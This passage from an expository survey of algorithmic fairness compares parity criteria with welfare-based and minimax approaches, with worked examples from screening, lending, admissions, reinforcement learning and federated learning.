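Suppose a screening tool finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 70 per cent in another, and each group has 1,000 cancers. Developers equalise the rates at 80 per cent. The second group now has 200 missed cancers instead of 300, perhaps with more false alarms. The first group has 200 instead of 100. Those 100 extra missed cancers did not help the second group, because the developers could have raised its rate to 80 per cent and left the first group's at 90.

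Loans from a fixed budget are different because accepting fewer people from one group lets the bank accept more from the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues direct their objection at cases where one group's loss does not allow another's gain. It therefore applies most clearly to error rates, since detecting cancer accurately in one patient does not usually make detection less accurate for another.

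A tool can preserve overall accuracy and still cause the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if a cancer affects less than 1 per cent of people, a tool that never reports it is more than 99 per cent accurate. Such a tool also has equal detection rates across groups, because it finds no cancers in any of them.

They call the underlying assumption "strict egalitarianism by default", because equality becomes the only value that the method can measure. They give four reasons to reject levelling down:

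- It needlessly harms people in the better-served group where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and can add to stigma.
- It wastes an opportunity to reduce long-standing inequalities, which is what equality law and fairness research are meant to do.
- It fails by the standards of many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worse-off, those that want everyone to have enough, and those that value equality alongside other things.

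The second reason needs more support than the others, because members of a badly served group might just as easily feel stigmatised if they saw that a tool worked much better for everyone else. The first reason is harder to rebut, since it depends only on missed cancers being bad for the people who have them.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group must reach. With a floor of 80 per cent, the screening tool would have to improve for the second group but could stay at 90 per cent for the first. A floor resembles the limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues impose on language models. It is closer to maximin welfare than to parity because it protects whoever is below it. One limitation is that, unlike parity, it allows any gap between the groups once both reach the floor, so rates of 80 and 99 per cent would pass.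 Someone also has to set the floor, and one that is too high may be impossible to reach with the available data.

### Reasons to keep measuring parity

*Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) defends demographic parity in at least some settings. One use is to detect discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a US agency guideline for employment decisions, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the highest group's rate is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4.

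Using a gap in rates between groups as a warning sign largely avoids the levelling-down objection. An investigator who finds a large gap can look for its cause, and may find a biased test or a missing data source whose repair would help the disadvantaged group. The investigator does not have to close the gap by rejecting more people from the other group. The danger arises when developers make closing the gap a training target.

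Parity is much easier to measure than welfare. An outside auditor can measure parity from just the decisions and people's group membership, but measuring welfare requires estimating how much each person gains from a loan and whether those gains are comparable. The company that made the decisions may supply these estimates and choose ones that favour its own policy, which is harder to do when the measure is a gap in selection rates.

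Demographic parity does not depend on labels of who is qualified. Foulds and Pan give the example of predicting students' grades for university admissions. Poverty and racism can lower a student's grades, so a perfectly accurate prediction would carry that disadvantage into the admissions decision. They repeat an analogy based on a 1965 speech by Lyndon Johnson: if judges stop a race to unshackle a runner who is 40 yards behind, letting the race continue from there doesn't make it fair. Equalised odds is more vulnerable to this problem because it compares people with the same label. A welfare function can take such disadvantages into account, but only if they are reflected in the scores.

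The remaining reply is that equality matters in itself. Foulds and Pan ask the reader to imagine a parent with one toy and two similarly behaved children, where taking turns seems fairer than giving the toy to the slightly better behaved child. The example supports sharing but not levelling down, because when one child gives up a turn, the other gets it. Levelling down would be like throwing the toy away. Someone who values equality can accept that this is equal in one respect and still think it is wrong. To defend levelling down, they would have to hold that equality outweighs the loss of the toy.

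Foulds and Pan leave parity in error rates out of their defence because they consider it less controversial, since better classification can improve it. This holds when developers improve the classifier for the group it serves badly. But they could instead equalise error rates by making the classifier worse for the other group, as in the screening example, so parity in error rates needs a defence too.

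### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Rawls's thought experiment, which Cousins used to derive several welfare functions, can test whether parity itself would appeal to the people affected. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) apply it to predictive models in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They ask which model someone would choose if they knew they would be one of the people it judges, but not which person they would be.

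In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Compared with the first model, the second leaves one person worse off by 0.02 and the other four better off by between 0.1 and 0.5. Heidari and colleagues measure fairness by the average of bᵖ, where b is a person's benefit and p is between 0 and 1. A lower p describes a more cautious person. At p = 0.5, the equal model scores 0.89 and the unequal one scores 1.00, so the person behind the veil of ignorance chooses the unequal one.

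If two models have the same average benefit, this measure always ranks the more equal one higher. It ranks a less equal model higher only if that model has a higher average benefit. Maximin welfare still ranks the equal model higher, because 0.8 is more than 0.78, but the only power means that do so are those with p below about −64, and hardly anyone would be that cautious about a possible loss of 0.02.

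Heidari and colleagues train models by minimising prediction error while keeping this measure of welfare above a chosen floor. The benefit depends on how the prediction compares with the true value. For a salary, it can be the predicted salary minus the deserved one, plus a constant. In their tests, accuracy fell as the floor rose and as they assumed more caution. Differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates consistently shrank, although the method does not use group membership. The effect on demographic parity varied with the type of task.

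The smaller error gaps are encouraging, but they may partly reflect how a model can meet the welfare floor. Higher predictions always count as more beneficial, so a model can raise welfare by accepting more people, including people who don't qualify. If it accepted everyone, every group would have a false negative rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 100 per cent, so the gaps would be zero even though the model was no better at identifying who qualifies.

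Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, ask the question more generally. One designer maximises accuracy subject to a parity constraint, which may be demographic parity, equalised odds, equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates. The other stands behind the veil and maximises

p₁φ(U₁) + p₂φ(U₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and U₁ and U₂ are their members' average utilities. The function φ rises ever more slowly, which makes the designer care more about the group that is worse off. A straight line for φ gives utilitarian welfare, and extreme caution gives maximin.

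The main example concerns two groups of patients of equal size. Suppose 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second need treatment, and the doctor can observe only each patient's group. A patient has a utility of 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Correct decisions, first group | Correct decisions, second group | Share treated among patients who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
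| Treat only the first group | 80% | 80% | 100% and 0% |
| Treat half of each group at random | 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 20% | 100% and 100% |

The designer behind the veil chooses the first rule, which gives both groups their highest average utility, but equalised odds rules it out. The doctor knows only each patient's group, so equalised odds requires treating both groups at the same rate, and the two groups' average utilities then always add up to 1. A looser version of equalised odds also rules out the first rule, because that rule produces the largest possible gap between the groups' rates.

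However, the example makes the welfare approach look better than it is. The 20 per cent of the second group who need treatment never get it, and group averages don't show this. All the errors in the first group are unnecessary treatments, while all those in the second are missed patients. If missing a patient is more than four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the designer behind the veil treats everyone, and equalised odds holds. Whether maximising welfare conflicts with equalised odds therefore depends on the utilities, which parity criteria don't include and the welfare designer has to get right.

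Liang and Lu prove that a designer who follows any of the four parity constraints, with any measure of accuracy, will choose differently from any designer behind the veil in at least one population. The proof assumes that different types of people want different decisions, as patients do, so it does not cover cases in which everybody wants to be accepted. In those cases, a welfare designer without a budget would accept everyone. The two approaches can still agree in particular populations. For example, if most patients in both groups need treatment, treating everyone maximises welfare and satisfies equalised odds.

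Parity as a universal rule therefore cannot be justified by this thought experiment. Liang and Lu are careful to add that parity may have some other justification, and the reasons in the previous subsection are candidates. They also describe a framework that contains both approaches. The designer maximises a function of average performance minus a penalty for unfairness. For a strict parity constraint, the penalty is infinite whenever the decisions break the constraint. For the welfare approach, the penalty is

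φ(average utility) − average of φ(each group's utility)

which grows as the groups' utilities move apart. If φ is the square root and two equal groups have utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.707 − 0.671, or about 0.04. It is zero when both have 0.5. Both designers thus penalise a difference between groups, but one measures it in decisions and the other in what the decisions do for people.

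*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) argues that earlier results on the best decision rules considered only error and selection rates, took equality as the goal and required full enforcement. Its method measures fairness by the average impact on members of each group, allows principles of justice other than equality, and covers partial fairness. Designers can then see how much performance they would lose for a small increase in fairness, instead of choosing only between full parity and none.

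### When maximising welfare leads to equal rates

Parity and welfare may coincide in the situations that matter, even if they differ in general. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) works out when this happens under alpha-fairness. It assumes a fixed number of places, which rules out the policies that reject more people from both groups.

Each person has a base utility b if rejected and a + b if selected, so a is the benefit of selection. Selecting that person raises alpha-fair welfare by

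Δ = ((a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α other than 1

Δ = log(a + b) − log(b), for α = 1

Welfare is then a constant plus the sum of Δ over everyone selected, so the best policy gives the places to the people with the highest Δ.

Chen and colleagues simplify this by giving everyone in the protected group the same base utility, lower than that of everyone else. Within each group, benefits range evenly from a minimum to a maximum. The policy first selects the people who would gain most, so Δ falls as it selects more of each group. When the places run out, the last person selected from each group must have the same Δ, unless the policy has selected everyone or no one from one of the groups. If these marginal gains differed, moving a place to the group with the higher gain would raise welfare. Demographic parity therefore holds only if the marginal gains happen to be equal when the policy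 has selected the same share of both groups.

In the first of Chen and colleagues' three scenarios, people are selected for job interviews, and members of the protected group are somewhat less likely to be hired afterwards. The benefit of selection ranges from 0.2 to 1 for them and from 0.5 to 1.5 for others. The protected group makes up a third of the population, and there are enough interviews for 60 per cent of the population. Chen and colleagues find that parity requires an alpha of 0.833. Illustrative base utilities of 0.6 for the protected group and 1.2 for others give almost the same alpha. The table uses these figures, and its last column compares the total benefit of selection with the highest possible total.

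| Alpha | Selected from the protected group | Selected from the other group | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 31% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.83 (parity) | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| 1 (Nash) | 67% | 57% | 96% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 84% |

Marginal benefits explain the pattern. When the policy has selected 60 per cent of each group, the last person selected from the protected group gains 0.52 and the last from the other group gains 0.9. A utilitarian would therefore move places to the other group. Nash welfare depends instead on proportional gains, which are 0.52/0.6, or 87 per cent, for the protected group and 0.9/1.2, or 75 per cent, for the other. Maximising it therefore means selecting the protected group at a higher rate than the other. Chen and colleagues observe that this is typical, so anyone who accepts Nash welfare as reasonable should often regard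 equal rates as too little for a disadvantaged group.

This conclusion depends heavily on how far apart the groups' base utilities are. In this scenario, Nash welfare selects a larger share of the protected group than of the other group only if the other group's base utility is more than about 1.73 (0.9/0.52) times as high. With base utilities of 0.8 and 1, it selects 43 per cent of the protected group and 68 per cent of the other. The zero point of the utility scale matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues allow a constant to be added to all utilities if some would otherwise be negative. Adding 1 to the figures in the table would leave every benefit unchanged, but Nash welfare would then select 48 per cent of the protected group and 66 per cent of the other. An analyst who claims that parity is too weak or too strong must therefore first defend an estimate of how badly off people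 are without the place.

The second scenario is university admission, where some talented but poor applicants gain more than anyone else. The benefit of admission ranges from 0.2 to 1 in the protected group and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the other. When there are places for only a quarter of the population, maximising utilitarian welfare selects 33 per cent of the protected group and 21 per cent of the other, regardless of applicants' base utilities. Parity therefore gives the disadvantaged group fewer places than a policy with no special concern for fairness.

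### When selection does harm

The pattern reverses in the third scenario, where the places are mortgages and failure to repay leads to eviction. The benefit ranges from −0.5 to 1 in the protected group, so a mortgage harms a third of its members. In the other group it ranges from 0.5 to 1. If the bank lends to 60 per cent of each group, the last borrower gains only 0.1 in the protected group, compared with 0.7 in the other. With base utilities of 0.6 and 1.2, these gains are 17 and 58 per cent. Maximizing Nash welfare therefore means lending to only 45 per cent of the protected group and 68 per cent of the other, and parity requires an alpha of about 2.3.

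If the bank lends to 80 per cent of the population, no value of alpha leads to parity. Equal rates would require mortgages for 80 per cent of the protected group, although only 67 per cent would benefit. Lending to the others would make them worse off, which does not raise a welfare function however much priority it gives to the worse-off. A regulator who saw only the lending rates might take the protected group's lower rate for discrimination, when it could equally result from concern for that group. A bank could misuse this argument by claiming that it rejects people for their own good, so the estimates of harm need independent checking.

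*Signed Exposure* (2026) examines a related problem in systems that direct attention to people when that attention can harm them. Such a system can give two groups equal exposure and an equal burden per person only if a certain average, taken over the top fraction of each group, is the same in both. Otherwise the designer has to choose between equal exposure and equal burden. In the paper's data, switching from the highest-yield policy to equal exposure reduced yield by only 0.2 to 2.3 per cent, because the two groups' distributions overlapped substantially.

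### Equalised odds and predictive rate parity

Chen and colleagues apply the same analysis to the other parity measures, using the weaker form of equalised odds that compares only qualified people. They suppose that 50 per cent of the protected group and 65 per cent of the other group are qualified, so that 60 per cent of the whole population is qualified. Within each group, qualified people benefit more and the policy selects them first. The requirements of each measure then depend on how the number of places compares with the number of qualified people.

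If the two numbers are equal, equalised odds and predictive rate parity both require the policy to select exactly the qualified people, who make up 50 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of the other. Both measures then amount to perfect accuracy and leave no room to favour the worse-off. With the illustrative base utilities for the interview scenario, this selection occurs at an alpha of about 0.58, below the 0.83 required for demographic parity.

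If there are places for only 25 per cent of the population, equalised odds becomes more useful. It requires the policy to select 42 per cent of the qualified people in each group, which is 21 per cent of the protected group and 27 per cent of the other. In the interview scenario, utilitarian welfare would give the protected group no places, so equalised odds improves its members' chances, though less than demographic parity, which would select 25 per cent of them. Predictive rate parity holds as long as the policy selects no more people from either group than are qualified, because everyone selected is then qualified. It holds even if all but one of the people selected come from the same group.

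If 80 per cent of the population is selected, some of those selected will be unqualified. Predictive rate parity then requires the policy to select 67 per cent of the protected group and 87 per cent of the other, so that three quarters of those selected in each group are qualified. Chen and colleagues conclude that the measure has limited use, because they think organisations will seldom want to select more people than are qualified. They allow that parole may be an exception. If released prisoners from a protected group reoffend less often than others, the parole board may have been holding that group to a stricter standard, and releasing more of its members would bring the rates together.

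This verdict on predictive rate parity depends on the assumption that the policy never selects an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one from the same group, but real classifiers often do. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that rejects 30 per cent of the people who would repay and accepts some who would not. In such cases, predictive rate parity indicates whether a positive decision is equally reliable for both groups, which the model leaves out. The analysis does not settle the argument over COMPAS, because that argument was about errors of this kind.

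*Fairness vs Performance* recounts earlier proofs that the most profitable way to satisfy demographic parity, or to equalise true or false positive rates, is to set a minimum predicted score for each group. With an imperfect classifier, the most profitable way to satisfy predictive rate parity may also require a maximum score. A bank following such a rule would turn away the applicants in one group who are most likely to repay, because accepting them would make that group's predictive rate too high.

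## Groups as objectives, and objectives that hide groups

Suppose a taxi company serves two equally large groups of passengers and scores every ride on speed and comfort, on scales where a given score is equally good for either. It can choose among four policies. Each pair of scores lists speed first and comfort second.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Average over all passengers | Largest gap between groups | Nash welfare of all four scores |
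|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 8) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | 6 | 4 |
| Q | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| R | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (5, 5) | 8 | 3 |
| S | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

Policy P balances speed and comfort perfectly but serves the second group far worse on both. Policy Q treats the groups identically but gives everybody fast, uncomfortable rides. Neither fairness across objectives nor group fairness therefore implies the other.

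A welfare function based only on average speed and comfort gives P, R and S the same score, because the averages are (5, 5) under all three. A parity measure gives Q and S the same score. Under R, both groups have a total of 10 but differ by 8 points on each criterion, so whether R counts as equal depends on whether the company compares totals or separate criteria.

The last column applies Nash welfare to four objectives, one for each combination of group and criterion. It ranks S first and gives P, Q and R lower scores because each is imbalanced in a different way. This works only if the company knows which group each passenger belongs to and keeps the groups' scores separate.

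### Making each group an objective

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's average loss as an objective for a classifier to minimise. They consider only Pareto-optimal classifiers, and among these they choose the one whose worst-off group has the lowest loss. If r₁(h), …, rₙ(h) are the groups' losses under classifier h, the goal is to

minimise the largest of r₁(h), …, rₙ(h) over all Pareto-optimal h

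This method is maximin welfare with losses in place of scores, plus a rule that a group's outcome must be improved whenever doing so leaves no other group worse off. Like group fairness, it requires someone to name the protected groups in advance, but it does not require their outcomes to be equal.

Minimax fairness can still produce equal losses across groups. If a Pareto-optimal classifier gives every group the same loss, it is also the minimax choice, because any classifier with a lower maximum group loss would be better for every group, which Pareto optimality rules out.

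If no such classifier exists, requiring equal losses helps neither group. Suppose the minimax classifier has losses of 0.30 and 0.20, and the best available classifier with equal losses gives both groups 0.35. Both groups do better under the minimax classifier. In general, no group does worse under it, because its highest loss can't be above the loss of any equal-loss classifier. A regulator who demands equality anyway could start from the minimax classifier and raise the second group's loss from 0.20 to 0.30. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers, but their method shows that it is a separate decision and measures the harm.

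Unequal losses can remain even when the groups don't compete. If the data reveal which group a person belongs to, a sufficiently flexible classifier can in effect use the best rule for each group. One group's outcomes may still be harder to predict, and then the only ways to close the gap in losses are to collect more informative data or to make predictions worse for the other group.

With two groups, choosing the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest gap between group losses gives the same result as minimising the worst loss, but with three groups the results can differ. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35, and another has 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The second has a smaller gap between the best and worst losses, 0.20 instead of 0.30, but its worst loss is higher, 0.45 instead of 0.40. Both can be Pareto-optimal because the third group has a lower loss under the second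 classifier.

To find the minimax classifier, the algorithm learns the weights of a weighted sum, as Park and colleagues' method does for policies. After each round of training, it shifts some weight towards the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss so far. It keeps the best classifier it has found.

The classifier needs to know people's groups only during training. This is an advantage where the law or missing records prevent a system from using group membership when it makes decisions.

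### What the worst-off group gains

In their main test, Martinez and colleagues predicted from clinical notes whether intensive care patients would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The smallest group made up 0.4 per cent of the data and the largest 57 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Method | All patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group | Gap between best and worst |
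|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Standard training did well overall because most patients survive, but it did poorly on those who died. Sampling all groups equally raised the worst group's accuracy by 48 points, and the minimax method added another 6. The last row is a clear case of levelling down, because adjusting for equal accuracy narrowed the gap by 6 points but also lowered the average across groups by 6 points, and the worst group gained nothing.

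Because the groups are defined partly by outcome, accuracy among patients who died is the share of deaths that the classifier predicted. The method therefore raises the lowest of the rates that equalised odds would make equal. This also means that part of the large improvement comes from better detection of a rare outcome, regardless of the patient's demographic group.

The gains were much smaller when the groups were purely demographic. On census income data, the same kind of simple model was right for 80.5 per cent of men and 92.3 per cent of women after standard training, and for 81.0 and 91.9 per cent after minimax training. An 11-point gap remained, and closing it would mostly have meant making worse predictions about women.

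Like maximin, minimax fairness gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, so it can leave other groups much worse off for a tiny improvement to a group whose outcomes are very hard to predict. The method also assumes that past discrimination has not distorted the labels.

### Groups that overlap

Choosing which groups to compare is hard because everyone belongs to several. Suppose a bank's loan applicants are divided equally into younger women, older women, younger men and older men. The bank accepts every younger woman and every older man and rejects everybody else. Women, men, younger people and older people all have an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, yet no older woman and no younger man gets a loan. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, a term from 2018 work by Kearns and colleagues.

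Listing every combination of attributes as an objective quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no attributes produce about a million combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) deals with this problem for agents that make a sequence of decisions. Each state of the environment has a list of attributes, such as the demographics of a neighbourhood that might receive disaster relief. A reward earned in a state counts for every group the state belongs to. The agent maximises its total reward while giving each group at least a minimum reward, α. Raising α as far as possible gives the maximin policy.

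The method works as a game. A regulator puts weights λ on groups that fall short of the minimum, and a learner then looks for the best policy under the adjusted reward

r(s, a) + the sum over groups g of λ_g × (r(s, a) × g(s) − α/H)

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The learner has an ordinary problem with a single reward. The regulator never goes through the groups one by one, but uses an optimisation routine to search for the group that is furthest behind.

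The researchers prove three guarantees, which become weaker as the problem becomes more general:

- If the number of states is manageable, the method comes close to the best policy in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a million groups, that logarithm is only about 14.
- If there are too many states to list, the method is still efficient for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. This assumes that the learner can solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems and the regulator can find the worst-off group, neither of which is always easy.
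- For arbitrary groups, a simpler version reaches the best policy eventually, but it may take extremely long.

All three produce a random mixture of policies that is fair on average, but a single policy in it may leave some group far below the minimum. To prevent this, the researchers propose counting only shortfalls, so that one policy's surplus for a group can't offset another policy's shortfall.

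They tested the simpler version on a small network in which an agent moves between nodes. The nodes fell into three groups by number of connections, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. An agent without constraints went to a well-connected node and stayed there, so one group got all the reward. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, the algorithm met all three minimums after a few rounds. If we ignore travel time, the best total under this minimum is 0.20 per step, compared with 0.30 without it. The highest minimum that all three groups can reach is about 0.055, for a total of 0.16.

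The test shows that the game settles quickly in an easy case. But each node belonged to exactly one group, so the test did not include the overlapping groups that motivate the method.

The method scores a group by the total reward from its states, not the average per person. Rewards are never negative, so older women can't score higher than women as a whole, and the lowest score always belongs to one of the narrowest combinations. A combination may therefore look badly off only because it is small. The framework allows a different minimum for each group, which could correct for size, but someone has to set those minimums.

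### Equal treatment on every task

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, keep the objectives and the groups separate. Their example is a recommendation system that should attract clicks and also keep users engaged over the long term. If developers require equality between groups only for clicks, one group may still lose interest and leave. Song and colleagues therefore limit the gap on each task:

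|Jᵢ(m) − Jⱼ(m)| ≤ ε, for every task m and every pair of groups i and j

Here Jᵢ(m) is group i's average return on task m. The taxi company's policy R would fail this rule because its totals are equal but its speed and comfort scores are not.

For small environments, they prove that the agent can stay within the limit while it is still learning. The agent must start with a policy known to be safely within the limit. As it gathers data, it computes the largest gap still plausible for each policy by combining an optimistic estimate for one group with a pessimistic estimate for the other. It uses only policies whose largest plausible gap is at most ε, and returns to the initial policy when it has too little data. With high probability, no episode then exceeds the limit. However, the agent learns more slowly, especially if the initial policy is already close to the limit.

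For larger problems they use an approximate method without this guarantee. They tested it on simulated robots with two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with two types of robot representing two social groups. They compared it with an earlier method that can limit the gap on only one task, which they alternated between the two. Limiting both gaps together reduced the larger one by 17 to 58 per cent relative to the earlier method in all six pairs of robots. The biggest reduction was from 392 to 166, for two versions of the same robot with feet of different sizes.

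These results are reasonable evidence that fairness on one task doesn't carry over to another, but they are weaker evidence about social groups. Some pairs were entirely different machines, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, and it is unclear why their returns should be equal. The method also trains a separate policy for each group, which many laws would restrict if the groups were women and men.

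Song and colleagues maximise the sum of the returns over tasks, so their method does not favour balance between tasks. The taxi company's policy Q, which gives everyone fast but uncomfortable rides, would satisfy every constraint. A designer who wants both kinds of fairness could keep the constraints and replace the sum with a welfare function that favours balance, provided the tasks' scores are comparable.

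### Fairness measures as extra rewards

Another approach turns group fairness into an objective. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, the agent receives one reward for performance and one for each fairness measure. For demographic parity in hiring, the fairness reward is the negative of the gap between the shares of men and women hired. Training produces many policies that trade off these rewards differently, and stakeholders choose between them afterwards. The framework suits organisations that can't say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness.

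The researchers tried it in two simulations. In one, an agent built a team of 100 employees from applicants who resembled the Belgian population. In the other, an agent decided which credit card transactions needed an extra identity check, with customers from two continents as the groups. The researchers used five measures of group fairness and two measures of individual fairness, which compare how the agent treats similar people or transactions.

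In the hiring simulation, an agent trained only on performance already did well on all five group measures, so the small loss of performance from adding a group measure is weak evidence about cases where performance and group fairness conflict. Individual fairness was harder to achieve. Policies trained only for demographic parity treated men and women alike but did poorly on one of the measures that compare similar applicants.

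Conflicts were sharper in fraud detection. Policies with nearly the same performance differed widely on equal opportunity and predictive parity. A company that looked only at performance could easily pick a policy that was much less fair than necessary, so a menu of policies is useful.

The result also depends on how far back the agent looks, because it measures fairness over a window of recent decisions to save computation. Suppose 20 applicants, ten men and ten women, are followed by another 20 with the same split. If the agent hires all the men and no women from the first set, then all the women and no men from the second, the hiring rates are equal over all 40 decisions but as unequal as possible within each set.

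When a list of objectives includes both performance and parity, balancing the two trades off an employer's interests against a measure of inequality. It doesn't by itself balance applicants' outcomes against each other. A designer who also wants to avoid levelling down needs to add a score for how well each group is doing.

### Clients that hide groups

So far the designer has known which groups to protect. In federated learning, the system may instead balance its results across clients, the data holders that train one model together without sharing their records. For example, hospitals can train a diagnostic model by sending updates to a central server while keeping patients' files where they are. Many methods aim for client fairness, which means the model should work about equally well for every client, or as well as possible for the worst-off client.

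A small gap between clients can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose the model's loss is 0.1 for one demographic group and 0.5 for another. The first hospital has 80 per cent of its patients from the first group, and the second hospital has 60 per cent. Their losses are

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

The gap in loss is 0.40 between the groups but only 0.08 between the hospitals. With two groups, the gap between hospitals equals the gap between groups multiplied by the difference in the hospitals' shares of patients from one group, here 0.2. If both hospitals had the same mix of patients, their losses would be equal however badly the model performed for one group.

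Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, prove when protecting the worst-off client also protects the worst-off group. They assume that members of a group look the same to the model at every client. A client's loss is then an average of the groups' losses, weighted by the client's composition. Training for the worst-off client amounts to choosing weights λ for the clients, and these imply weights for the groups:

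weight of group a = the sum over clients k of (share of group a at client k) × λₖ

Weighting clients can only produce group weights that are mixtures of the clients' group compositions. If one of these mixtures solves the worst-group problem, the worst-client solution is also a worst-group solution. Otherwise, the two solutions can differ.

For the two hospitals, the second group's weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose the model has an adjustable setting x between 0 and 1, and the groups' losses are x² and (1 − x)². With a weight of μ on the second group, the best setting is x = μ. The worst-off group does best at x = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25, but this requires a weight of 0.5, which is outside the hospitals' range. Training for the worst-off hospital gives x = 0.4 instead. The hospitals' losses are then 0.20 and 0.24, which looks fair, but the groups' losses are 0.16 and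 0.36.

A third hospital with 70 per cent of its patients from the second group would extend the range of weights to 0.7. The two solutions would then coincide at x = 0.5. They always coincide if every group has a client that serves only that group, because any weights are then possible.

Papadaki and colleagues also propose an algorithm that targets groups directly. The server keeps one weight per group. Each client takes a training step using these weights, then sends the server the updated model and its loss on each group. The server averages the models and raises the weights of groups with high losses. This produces the same model that an equivalent central algorithm would produce from the pooled records.

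The test used 40 clients and the census income data, with four groups defined by sex and by income above or below $50,000. The table shows the loss for each group.

| Training goal | How clients hold the data | Men, lower income | Men, higher income | Women, lower income | Women, higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Same mixture at every client | 0.255 | 0.697 | 0.081 | 1.121 |
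| Worst client | Same mixture at every client | 0.263 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 1.096 |
| Worst client | Men and women at separate clients | 0.274 | 0.757 | 0.094 | 1.285 |
| Worst client | One group per client | 0.418 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.349 |
| Worst group | Same mixture at every client | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.347 |

When every client had the same mixture of groups, training for the worst client gave almost the same result as minimising the average loss. The lemma predicts this, because only one set of group weights is possible. When each client held a single group, training for the worst client matched training for the worst group, as the lemma also predicts.

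The third row shows that a client's average loss can be misleading. Women with higher incomes had by far the highest loss, but they made up only about a tenth of the women. The clients with women's records therefore had an average loss of roughly 0.2, compared with roughly 0.4 for the clients with men's records, so a method that prioritized the worst-off client would have focused on reducing the men's loss.

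Protecting the worst-off group raised the average loss over everyone from about 0.33 to 0.42. Women with lower incomes had nearly five times the loss under worst-group training as under worst-client training with the same mixture. Worst-group training reduced the highest group loss much less when the groups weren't defined partly by the outcome. In a test on employment data with nine racial groups and the same mixture at every client, that loss fell only from 0.555 to 0.545.

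### Whom client fairness serves

Client fairness is harder to defend when the clients are not people. Papadaki and colleagues note that a client may be a user's device, an organisation or one of a company's data centres. Protecting the worst-off client protects a person if each client is one person's phone, but equal performance between data centres has no value unless it improves the service for somebody.

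Hospitals fall between these cases. A hospital that contributes records may have a claim to a model that works for it, but that model can still fail a minority of the hospital's patients. Some methods give better models to clients that contribute more, which discourages free-riding. Papadaki and colleagues warn that this could further penalise clients whose patients belong to the groups the model already serves worst.

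Group fairness can also hide differences between clients if the lemma's assumption fails. Suppose the model's loss is 0.5 for all patients at a hospital with old scanners and 0.1 for all patients at a hospital with new ones. If each group has as many patients at one hospital as at the other, every group has an average loss of 0.3, and a method that compares only groups would miss the difference between hospitals. Client fairness would direct attention to the patients at the hospital with old scanners. If each hospital reported losses separately for each group, developers could detect both problems, but the smallest groups at each hospital may have too few patients for a reliable estimate.
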